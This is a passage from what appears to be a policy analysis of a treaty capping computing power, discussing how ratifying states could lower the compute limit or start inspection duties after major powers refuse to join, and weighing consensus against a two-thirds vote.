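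After either refusal, the states that had ratified could use the review to lower the computing limit to keep up with progress, update the capacity figures, or start the reporting and inspection duties among themselves. If these steps required consensus, any one of those states could block them, and the review might end like an Article XIV conference, with an appeal to the missing government. A two-thirds vote would prevent a single state from blocking them. As in Ramaker's formula, a state that had ratified but opposed the early start could delay its own membership until both powers had joined.
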